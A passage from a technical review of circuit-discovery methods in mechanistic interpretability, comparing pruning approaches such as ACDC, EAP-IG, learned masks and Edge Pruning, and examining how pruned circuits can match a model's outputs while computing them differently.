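where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, τ is now a faithfulness target for that behaviour, and w and λ are weights. Cutting edges always raises the first term. The second subtracts a heavy penalty once f falls below the target.

Khadka tested the policy on the training families and on seven new behaviours, after briefly training it further for each new one. The table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9 on four of the ten.

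| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | None within 3,000 | 290 |
| Capital of a country | None (best 0.72) | 3,000 | 650 (reaches 0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten behaviours. MechRL needs only about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, while ACDC averaged about 8,300. But training MechRL's policy took some 600,000 passes, so it would save passes overall only after about a hundred behaviours. Extra training on a new behaviour takes about 40,000 passes, more than ACDC uses to find a circuit. Without that training, MechRL's circuits are larger and often less faithful. For the syllogism, the circuit had 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.83, instead of 290 edges and 0.92.

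Khadka presents the work as evidence that pruning is a learnable skill, and doesn't claim that it saves compute. The evidence is reasonably good. If Khadka had kept the same number of edges by taking those with the highest EAP-IG scores, between 30% and 50% of the edges in the policy's circuits would have been left out. Deleting those low-ranked edges made the circuit less faithful on nine of ten behaviours, so EAP-IG had undervalued them.

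### Circuit Condensation: changing the model to fit the circuit

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, drops the assumption that the model has to stay fixed. The method repeats a loop:

1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Cut the weakest 30%.
3. Train a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, so that the pruned model's output distribution matches the original model's. The original weights stay frozen.
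4. Accept the cut if accuracy on the task stays within 0.05 of its starting value and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo the round and try a smaller cut, down to 5% of the edges.

Senthil Kumar ran this on four behaviours in eight models, for 32 settings in total. In 30 of them, the circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, by a factor of 8.1 on average and 316 at most. To check whether the retraining mattered, Senthil Kumar ran the same loop with no adapter. These circuits were larger than those found with the adapter in 29 of the 32 settings, by a factor of 7.4 on average, so most of the gain comes from changing the weights, not from a better search.

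Nineteen of the circuits had 13 edges or fewer, few enough to test every subset. In eleven of them, no smaller subset of the edges passed the accuracy test, although a smaller circuit could still exist elsewhere in the network. In the worst case, the loop had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

The retrained circuits' outputs agree well with the original model's. The circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the KL divergence from the original was 0.056, against 0.50 for a comparable circuit without retraining. The retrained circuits also predicted the original model's mistakes better than circuits of equal size without retraining in 10 of the 11 settings where Senthil Kumar could compare them.

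This evidence is weaker than it looks because the adapter was trained to match the original outputs. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the training constrains outputs and not internals. The evidence about internals is mixed. Nearly all the retained edges also appear in the larger circuits that EAP-IG finds in the original model, which suggests that the loop doesn't create new routes. But the condensed circuit kept only 17 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues documented in GPT-2 small, along with 7 others. A circuit found without retraining contained 25 of the 26, but had 61 heads in total.

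Another experiment replaced the signal that tells the Name Mover Heads which name to ignore. If the model follows the algorithm that Wang and colleagues described, the answer should flip. It flipped 93% of the time in the condensed circuit but only 65% of the time in the unmodified model. Part of that gap must come from the unmodified model's other edges, which can carry the old signal around the intervention. Still, the condensed circuit fits the described algorithm better than the model does, so it is probably a simplified version of the model's mechanism. The safest interpretation is that a condensed circuit describes the retrained model and also predicts the original's outputs well.

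### Redundant and cancelling parts

All these methods start from the effect of removing part of the network. The two toy models introduced earlier show where this goes wrong, for example with a threshold of 0.5.

In the redundant pair, y = max(a, b), removing either part alone has an effect of 0. A method that measures both effects in the whole model and then cuts everything below the threshold removes both parts, and y falls to 0. ACDC avoids this because it measures each effect after the earlier cuts. It removes whichever part it visits first, which makes the other essential, so it keeps that one. The resulting circuit gives the right output, but which part it keeps depends only on the visiting order, and the circuit doesn't show that the removed part could have done the same job.

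In the cancelling pair, a adds 3 and b subtracts 3. Removing either part alone changes the output by 3, so both methods keep both parts, even though removing them together would leave the output unchanged.

| | Redundant pair | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Measure singly, cut together | Keeps neither, y = 0 instead of 1 | Keeps both, y = 2 |
| Remove in sequence | Keeps one, y = 1 | Keeps both, y = 2 |

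This assumes that the rule counts changes in either direction. If it counts only decreases in y, as when ACDC maximises the logit difference, it discards b, because removing b raises y to 5. It then keeps a, and y is higher in the circuit than in the full model. Such a rule removes the Negative Name Mover Heads from circuits in the same way.

Conmy and colleagues tested a tiny transformer that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), which is 1 if either input is 1, so the inputs are redundant when both are 1. ACDC kept one input. A gradient ranking, adapted from a 2019 method for compressing networks, kept neither, because the function is flat when both inputs are 1. EAP-IG should do better. If the blending moves a and b from 0 to 1 together, the function rises for the first half of the path, so with enough blends each input gets a score of about 0.5 in size. EAP-IG would then keep both inputs, which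 preserves the output but is one more than it needs.

### Backup heads

Some parts of language models compensate when others are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, the effect of another attention layer increased and partly made up for the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found such self-repair in several families of models, on ordinary text, when they removed single attention heads. The repair was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the removed head's effect.

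The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are the best-documented case. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three main Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing those three and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

A circuit that keeps the main heads and omits the backups can still reproduce the model's output, since the backups do little while the main heads work. But it leads to a false prediction about the model. If the three main heads are removed, the circuit should lose most of its preference for the right name, while the real model barely changes. Senthil Kumar's condensed circuit has this problem to some extent, because it keeps all three main heads but omits three of the eight backups.

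Scores taken from the intact model are poor at identifying backups. Gong and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a documented backup above some other head, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing heads one at a time scored 0.60, and the best gradient method scored 0.67. Their own method scored 0.94. It measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the redundant pair, b's effect would grow from 0 to 1 once a was removed. But the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40.

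Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when a part is removed. They varied a signal gradually instead of deleting it, mostly on a true-or-false task in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those opposed the signal even in the intact model. Their opposition weakened as the signal did, and on this account that weakening is what looks like repair. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit behaved this way.

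Removing parts one at a time can mislead when one part counteracts another. Suppose y = 2 + a + b, where a = 3 and b is always −0.8 times a, so y is 2.6. Removing a also sets b to zero, so y falls by only 0.6. Removing b alone raises y by 2.4. If the criterion prunes any part whose removal changes y by less than 1, it prunes a, which drives the output, and keeps b, which dampens it.

Gong and colleagues' result fits this account somewhat poorly, since a strong counterweight should stand out when removed alone, but single removals ranked the backups barely better than chance. However, the two teams measured effects differently. Ahmad and colleagues also chose most of their units because they had a readable connection to truth and falsity, so the proportions they found may not hold elsewhere.

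## Pruning with learned masks

Measuring components one at a time misses effects that appear only when several are removed together. Another family of methods decides which components to keep by considering them all at once. Each component gets a mask, a number from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept) that multiplies its contribution. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, then adjusts all the masks together while the model's weights stay frozen.

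### The objective

Let m be the list of masks. The method looks for the m that minimises

D(m) + λ · S(m),

where D(m) is the distance between the masked model's output and the target model's, usually the KL divergence averaged over many prompts, and S(m) is the circuit size. The coefficient λ is the price of keeping a component. At λ = 0.001, dropping a component pays off if it raises the divergence by less than 0.001, given the current masks of all the others. The threshold τ in ACDC works in a similar way, but ACDC never reconsiders a cut, whereas a mask can fall early in training and rise again later. Some methods fix a target size instead and adjust λ during training until the circuit reaches it.

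Gradient descent moves in small steps, so a mask of 0.3 needs a meaning. Most of these methods blend two activations. If an edge carries y on the original prompt and ỹ on the corrupted one, a mask z makes it carry

z · y + (1 − z) · ỹ.

An edge with clean value y = (2, 1) and corrupted value ỹ = (0, 1) carries (0.6, 1) when its mask z is 0.3. At z = 1 it carries the clean value, and at z = 0 it carries the corrupted value, as in activation patching.

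### Making near-binary masks trainable

The size term is hard to optimize because the number of non-zero masks stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Fractional masks are also a problem, because values like 0.3 leave it unclear which parts belong to the circuit, and rounding them at the end can change the output.

The usual solution is the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2018 for compressing networks. Training draws each mask at random in four steps:

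1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β), where σ is the sigmoid function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

Each component has its own α, which gradient descent adjusts, while β is a constant, often about 0.66. Stretching and clipping give the mask a substantial chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. At log α = 0, the mask is 0 in 17% of draws and 1 in another 17%. At log α = 3, it is 1 in about 80% of draws and 0 in 1%, and at log α = −3 these proportions swap.

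The probability that a mask is above 0 is σ(log α + 1.58), which changes smoothly with α. The sum of these probabilities is the expected circuit size, which replaces the count in the objective. After training, a common rule is to keep every component whose probability is above one half.

The main alternative is the straight-through estimator, which rounds each mask to 0 or 1 when it runs the model but computes the gradient as if it had used a smooth curve. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, but the model always runs with binary masks.

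### Joint masks on the toy models

The table gives the total loss for the two toy models introduced earlier, with the squared error in y as the output loss and λ = 0.1.

| | Redundant pair: y = max(a, b) | Cancelling pair: y = 2 + a + b |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Keep only a | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Keep only b | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Keep neither | 1 | 0 |

The best circuit keeps exactly one part of the redundant pair. The size penalty pushes both masks down, but y depends only on the larger one, so only the larger gets pushed back up and the smaller falls to 0. Masks usually start from random values, so the choice between a and b is arbitrary.

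In the cancelling pair, the best circuit keeps neither part. The output is 2 + 3m_a − 3m_b, where m_a and m_b are the two masks, so lowering both masks together from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 2. A method that removes one part at a time keeps both, because removing either one alone changes the output by 3.

The joint mask therefore finds a smaller circuit, but unlike the larger one, it gives the wrong output when b = −1. A wider set of prompts could prevent this. If half of them had b = −1, the mask with the lowest loss would keep both parts.

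### From differentiable masking to Edge Pruning

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, used masks to look for the smallest set of units whose replacement would flip a prediction, for example by changing a verb from singular to plural. They tested an LSTM, an older type of language model, with 1,300 hidden units. Replacing five of them with learned values flipped the verb in about 89% of cases. An extra loss term discouraged changes to the model's other predictions. REINFORCE, which estimates gradients from random trials, took at least seven times as long as this method and, when tuned for similar accuracy, found larger sets.

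Conmy and colleagues found that an earlier mask-learning method, which masked nodes, did worse than ACDC at circuit discovery. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues masked edges instead in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). This takes a lot of memory because each node reads its own mixture of original and corrupted values, so the program has to store every component's output separately instead of keeping one running total in the residual stream.

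Edge Pruning was tested on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with 30 sentence templates. The table compares circuits that keep 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Both older methods did worse than guessing at random between the two names, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning needed 1.2% of the edges to match an ACDC circuit with 3.2%, which makes its circuit 2.65 times smaller. The advantage was much smaller on two simpler tasks, a single-template version and the choice between "he" and "she". The comparison leaves out EAP-IG, the stronger gradient method.

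Comparing a pruned circuit with one known to be correct is a better test than comparing it with one found by hand. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on small transformers that Tracr had compiled from short programs, so they knew the correct circuits in advance. Edge Pruning recovered the circuit exactly for both programs they tried.

They also pruned CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with 3.87 million edges, on logical expressions such as "(True and False) or True". With an instruction in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the whole model. With worked examples in the prompt, one of 1,464 edges reached 87%, compared with 89%. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

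The two circuits share 653 edges, which Bhaskar and colleagues interpret as evidence that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. It is hard to say how much the remaining differences mean, because circuits for the same task can also differ between pruning runs. When they pruned GPT-2 small for the same tasks from 12 random starts, the circuits were almost equally faithful each time. But any two typically had only 50% to 70% of their combined edges in common, as one would expect if many choices were like the one between a and b in the redundant pair.

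*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. It uses zero ablation and the straight-through estimator. Its loss includes a completeness term that pushes the network towards random guessing when the circuit is removed. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, DiscoGP kept 1.8% of the weights and 2% of the edges and chose the right name every time. With the circuit removed, the rest of the network scored 49%, which is about chance.

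In the same test, an ACDC circuit with 2.5% of the edges scored only 52%. The comparison is harsh on ACDC, because its edges were chosen using activations from corrupted prompts in place of removed edges, while the test used zeros. Yu and colleagues defend using zeros. They found that activations on original and corrupted prompts were nearly identical on this task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, so a "removed" edge can still pass on a lot of information. It can, but a corrupted prompt is meant to preserve everything except the detail under study. Whether passing on that information is a flaw depends on whether the circuit is supposed to explain how the model picks the right name or everything it needs to produce a name at all.

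### Smaller components and cheaper searches

Edges between whole heads and MLP layers are still coarse. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, learn masks for whole attention and MLP layers, single heads and single neurons in one run. If the mask of an MLP layer ends at 0, the method also removes all its neurons.

On indirect object identification, the new method's circuit dropped 76% of the heads, half of the MLP layers and well over half of the MLP neurons, while Edge Pruning's circuit dropped 43% of the heads and no MLP layers. This comparison favours the new method, because Edge Pruning counts as keeping any MLP layer that is still connected to its circuit. The new circuit was less faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.47 against 0.17 for Edge Pruning, although both chose the right name about 95% of the time. On the greater-than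 task about the dates of a war, the divergences were almost equal (0.048 and 0.044), and the new circuit needed only nine heads.

The savings in computation are clearer. The method took 350 seconds and 6 GB of memory, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. It also ran on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 with a single 40 GB GPU. However, it identifies which nodes matter without showing which of them exchange information.

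Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, remove the need to write corrupted prompts. They blend each activation with random noise that has the same mean and spread as the component's activations across a batch of prompts:

ĥ = w · h + (1 − w) · noise.

The weight w replaces the mask. The objective is the KL divergence plus an estimate of how much information about the original activations gets through. This follows the information bottleneck idea from information theory. At the end, the method keeps the components with the highest weights.

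IBCircuit beat ACDC and EAP on indirect object identification and greater-than when the components were edges. When the components were attention heads, ACDC did better on greater-than in small circuits. Bian and colleagues suggest that this task is harder to learn because many years are correct. They also tried hard concrete masks in place of the noise on greater-than. The noise gave better circuits above about 45 heads. Below that, the hard concrete masks gave the correct years more probability, but every circuit of that size was already far from the target model.

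In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) aim to speed up Edge Pruning by first running EAP with a generous threshold and discarding the edges with the lowest scores. They then run Edge Pruning on the rest. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with 6% of the edges kept, this took 1,579 seconds instead of 2,921, and the KL divergence was nearly the same (0.188 and 0.190).

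The hybrid circuit also kept four heads that pass on the signal about the repeated name, some of which EAP alone had cut at this size. However, Edge Pruning can't recover an edge that the first stage discards. Scores from the intact model identify backup heads poorly, so a stricter first stage would probably lose them. Gu and colleagues tested one task in one model and didn't tune the threshold, so it isn't clear how many edges the first stage has to keep for other tasks and models.

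### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

All these methods prune a model without changing how it is trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to be easier to prune. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

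Their pruning algorithm works on nodes, which are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream:

1. Give every node a parameter between −1 and 1, and keep the node if the parameter is positive.
2. Replace the output of every removed node with its average over the training data.
3. Minimise the task loss plus a coefficient times the number of nodes kept, using a sigmoid curve for the gradient of the on–off step.
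4. After training, search for the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 on the right answer.
5. Rescale and shift the circuit's final logits to fit the task better.

Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the last step is principled. This step gives the circuit two adjustable numbers that the target model doesn't have. They also retune the settings for every model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time.

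Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary dense models with a similar loss on the training data. Part of this difference arises because Gao and colleagues measure size in edges, which are non-zero weights between kept nodes. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model and perhaps a handful in a sparse one, even though both circuits have the same number of nodes. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to follow, but the factor of 16 doesn't mean that the sparse circuits have 16 times fewer nodes.

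The smallest circuits are simple enough to describe completely. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer writes two signals at the opening quotation mark, one that marks its position and one that distinguishes single from double quotes. A later attention head uses the first signal to find that position and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The unpruned model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is much stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss, because it tests a prediction about the unpruned model.

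Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. They are useful as a test bed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their non-zero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

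### Matching the model or doing the task

The methods differ in what counts as a good output and in what replaces the removed parts.

| Method | Components | Output term in the loss | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | Edges | KL divergence from the target model | Corrupted prompt |
| DiscoGP | Weights and edges | Probability of the target model's top answer | Zero |
| Multi-granular node pruning | Layers, heads, neurons | KL divergence plus a margin for the right answer | Corrupted prompt |
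| IBCircuit | Heads or edges | KL divergence from the target model | Random noise |
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons and channels | Probability of the right answer | Average over training data |

A loss based on the right answer can favour a circuit that does better on the task than the model. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, while a circuit gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The circuit's task loss is 0.01, compared with 0.51 for the model, but its KL divergence from the model is 1.18. Pruning with a task loss therefore tends to remove the Negative Name Mover Heads, as ACDC does when it maximises the logit difference.

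Yu and colleagues reject KL divergence as too strict about words irrelevant to the task. Their own loss uses the answer that the target model prefers, whether or not it is correct, but trains the circuit to be as certain of that answer as possible.

Haider and colleagues' measurements on indirect object identification show the effect. DiscoGP's circuit had a logit difference of 8.75, against 3.62 for Edge Pruning's, and its divergence from the model over the whole vocabulary was 6.69, against 0.17. Zero ablation may explain some of this gap. But a circuit describes the model poorly if it is far more confident than the model and distributes its other probabilities differently. A task loss is reasonable for testing whether a small part of the network can do the task at all, but matching the model's output is the better objective for explaining the model.

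The replacement value also matters. Gao and colleagues chose averages because corrupted prompts can hide part of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Patching from one prompt to the other leaves that name intact, so pruning would omit the parts that copy it. Haider and colleagues worry instead that with zeros or averages, the search may find a new solution rather than the one the model uses. They point out that even untrained networks contain subnetworks that do a task well, so choosing what to remove can itself be a form of training.

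### The only ablation tested

A finished mask describes a single ablation, in which every removed component takes its replacement value at the same time. If a circuit keeps 400 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, there are more than 10^9,500 ways to restore some of the other 31,600, and the final circuit's loss measures none of them. Training with random masks tests some of these partial ablations early on, but they become rare as the mask values settle near 0 and 1.

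The mask was also found by searching for an ablation that leaves the output intact, so its low loss is weak evidence that other ablations would be harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues object to this kind of test because it requires the output to stay the same for only one setting of the masks. Their alternative gives each mask a permitted range and requires the output to stay the same across the whole range.

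Some of these researchers run extra checks. Yu and colleagues remove the circuit and confirm that the rest of the network fails, as do Gao and colleagues. Bian and colleagues train with noise but score the finished circuit with corrupted activations, a replacement that the search never used. Bhaskar and colleagues cut single edges from both the circuit and the full model. Every edge that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but some edges mattered only in the circuit, possibly because the mask had removed their backups.

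None of these checks restores only some of the removed parts. In the cancelling pair, the empty circuit passes with a perfect score, but restoring *a* alone would raise *y* from 2 to 5.

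## How a small circuit can reproduce an output by a different computation

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' study on a smaller scale and compared the pruned circuits with the models they came from. The circuits were again small and easy to read, but some of them worked differently from the original models.

### The replication

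Drori did this work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published it on the forum LessWrong. The target models were two-layer transformers that Drori trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One model was dense, and the other three had one non-zero weight in every 64, 200 or 500. Circuit size counts nodes, which are single neurons or single channels. There were three tasks:

- Pronouns: continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he".
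- Simplified indirect object identification: continue "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "her", which refers to the first name.
- Question marks: end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

Drori's pruning algorithm closely follows Gao and colleagues', but it sets removed nodes to zero instead of to their average. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the question mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

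The circuits also had plausible explanations. In one circuit for question marks, a head reads a signal that is positive on words like "do" and "why" and negative on pronouns, and it gives more weight to earlier words. The total is therefore positive for "do you" and negative for "you do", which separates questions from statements.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori then changed the correct answers in the pronoun task to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". No ordinary story follows this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 on the required word. The real pronoun task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

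The real task needs fewer nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But if 30 nodes are enough for a task that the model never learned, a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence that the model works the way the circuit does. The comparison covers only one nonsense task, so it doesn't show how small a circuit must be for its size to be convincing.

A common control is to compare a circuit with random ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that each of its 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. The nonsense circuit would presumably also beat random sets of 30 nodes, because pruning optimised only the circuit. A nonsense task is a stricter control, since the search is as free to choose nodes for the nonsense task as for the real one.

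The task loss is part of the problem. Pruning to match the model's output instead would rule out the nonsense circuit, but not a circuit that reaches the model's answer by a different computation. Drori's other experiments found circuits of this second kind.

### Missing attention and changed roles

In the target model, one head in the last layer attends strongly from the final token to the name. A pruned circuit for the pronoun task uses the same head but keeps none of its query or key nodes. Every position then gets the same attention score, so the head averages evenly over the sentence. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and only very weakly to other words, so the average contains little except the name.

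A researcher who studied only this circuit would miss the step in which the model locates the name. The two mechanisms also behave differently on longer sentences, where an even average dilutes the name's signal but focused attention largely preserves it.

Drori also found nodes whose activations mean something different after pruning:

| Node | In the circuit | In the target model |
|---|---|---|
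| Layer 0, node 1651 (simplified indirect object task) | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, node 244 (same task) | Its value at the final token depends on the gender of the first name | Its value there does not depend on the first name |
| Layer 1 MLP output, node 1455 (question marks) | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions from statements |

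Node 1651 is the mildest case. If its values for female and male names are −1 and 0 in the circuit and 0 and 1 in the model, both values have shifted by the same amount and the difference between them is unchanged. The other two nodes carry information in the circuit that they do not carry in the model. This can happen because a node adds up its inputs. If one input adds 1 for female names and another subtracts 1 for them, the total does not depend on gender. Removing the second input makes the total depend on gender.

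Components that survive pruning can change their role in larger models too. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 by weight size, a common way to compress models. Pruning 30% of the MLP neurons left all 26 heads of the indirect object circuit in place, but the contributions of the Name Mover Heads changed sign. The model then chose the right name on only 17.7% of prompts, far below chance. The survival of a head therefore doesn't show that it still does the same job.

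### Circuits that fail on new prompts

Drori pruned for the simplified indirect object task using only prompts in which the two names have opposite genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of these prompts. The intended rule outputs the pronoun that matches the first name, while a shortcut outputs the pronoun that does not match the second name. Both complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". If Alex, a male name in this dataset, replaces Mia, the intended rule still gives "him", but the shortcut gives "her".

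Drori ran the pruning 100 times on one model, changing only the random starting masks and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. The target model completes opposite-gender prompts correctly 89% of the time and same-gender prompts 81% of the time. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the shortcut would.

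Drori concludes that the model must have been using the intended rule. The model must at least rely mostly on that rule, but the drop from 89% to 81% is consistent with it also containing a weak version of the shortcut, which pruning may have isolated. Even so, the circuit predicts the wrong answer in cases where the model is usually right.

Pruning to match the model's output instead of the correct answer would probably not have solved this, because the two rules agree on every prompt in the pruning set. Adding same-gender prompts would distinguish the rules, but only a researcher who already suspects the shortcut would know to add them.

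### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

So few nodes can be enough partly because of the final layer normalisation, just before the model computes the logits. Removing nodes makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation divides what remains by a smaller number. Drori confirmed that the stream entering the final normalisation was smaller in the pruned models.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, a signal for the right answer and some unrelated content. If we ignore the subtraction of the mean, layer normalization divides both entries by their root mean square. The circuit keeps a tenth of the signal and none of the unrelated content.

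| | Signal | Other content | Divisor | Signal after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 4 | 8 | 6.32 | 0.63 |
| Circuit | 0.4 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.41 |
| Circuit with the model's divisor | 0.4 | 0 | 6.32 | 0.06 |

The circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, with only a tenth of the signal. The pronoun circuit probably benefits from this amplification, because if it averages evenly over seven tokens, only a seventh of the name's signal reaches the final position.

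To prevent this, Drori ran the target model on each batch of prompts, saved its divisors and used them in the circuit. With these frozen divisors, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss, so rescaling explains much of why the circuits found without freezing were so small.

Freezing did not reliably produce circuits that behave like the model. In the model with a residual stream of 3,072 channels, it improved the circuits' answers on same-gender prompts. In the model with 1,024 channels, it made them worse, which surprised Drori. The 100 runs for each model share one set of tuned pruning settings, so a lucky or unlucky choice could explain the disagreement. Freezing also doesn't remove the shortcut, which is unsurprising because a circuit can follow the wrong rule with or without amplification.

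### Removed parts that opposed each other

A commenter on Drori's post suggested another mechanism. The commenter, a researcher on the team that developed parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into small pieces, had seen similar results when pruning graphs of those pieces. They proposed that a search can remove many parts that matter to the computation, as long as the effects of those parts cancel out. The cancelling pair is the simplest case, and a large network offers far more combinations.

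Suppose 20 parts each add a number between −1 and 1 to a logit. There are about a million ways to choose which parts to remove, and the resulting totals lie in a range no wider than 20. Neighboring totals are at most 0.00002 apart on average, so some choice comes very close to almost any total in that range. A real circuit has to work on many prompts at once, which is much harder. But there are thousands of nodes to choose from in Drori's models, and the nonsense task requires only two different answers.

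Pruning searches for the unusual cases where removing a component helps performance, which weakens one of Gao and colleagues' arguments for mean ablation. They accept that mean ablation can push a model into unusual internal states, but argue that such states should harm performance much more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make models look more interpretable than they are. That is reasonable for removals that a researcher picks without looking at the result.

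Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, under which a circuit must still work when an irrelevant node is set to any value that node takes on the training data. In early results, they found this condition much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

Drori's results don't show that the circuits in the original study are wrong. Drori used smaller models, trained them on ordinary language instead of code, and replaced pruned activations with zeros instead of averages. Gao and colleagues also used their bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict mistakes that the unpruned model makes. As Drori says, the results are evidence against the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is a good idea.

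*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores circuits of neurons by mean-ablating everything outside them. It also tests completeness, meaning that removing the circuit should do about as much damage as ablating the whole model. The completeness test can reveal important parts missing from the circuit, but it doesn't check whether the kept parts work as they do in the full model.

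### Zeros, averages and optimal constants

Drori replaced pruned nodes with zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later regretted it. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Another commenter found that averages generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. Nobody in the exchange explained the difference, so it isn't safe to assume that either value always gives the smaller circuit.

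Zeroing components can also help a circuit by removing parts that interfere with the task. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept selected attention heads active and zeroed the rest. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only a control group of heads with almost no measured importance preserved the most accuracy on several languages. Removing those heads hurt performance much less than removing the circuit, so the model did not rely mainly on them.

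The replacement value also changes how single heads rank. In tests by Gong and colleagues, removing one head at a time to find backup heads scored 0.60 with zeros as the replacement value and 0.75 with averages. Their own method scored at least 0.94 with all four replacement values they tried.

In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six choices involved in any ablation test: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

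A clear example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One edge carries information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and under this criterion the edge is not part of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zeros removes the position information, so under that criterion the edge is part of the circuit.

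Conmy and colleagues searched for a circuit by replacing activations with those from other prompts, but their correct answer was the circuit for replacement with zeros. None of their three search methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues matched the correct answer to the replacement value and had all three methods ablate edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly. They concluded that the ablation partly determines the task.

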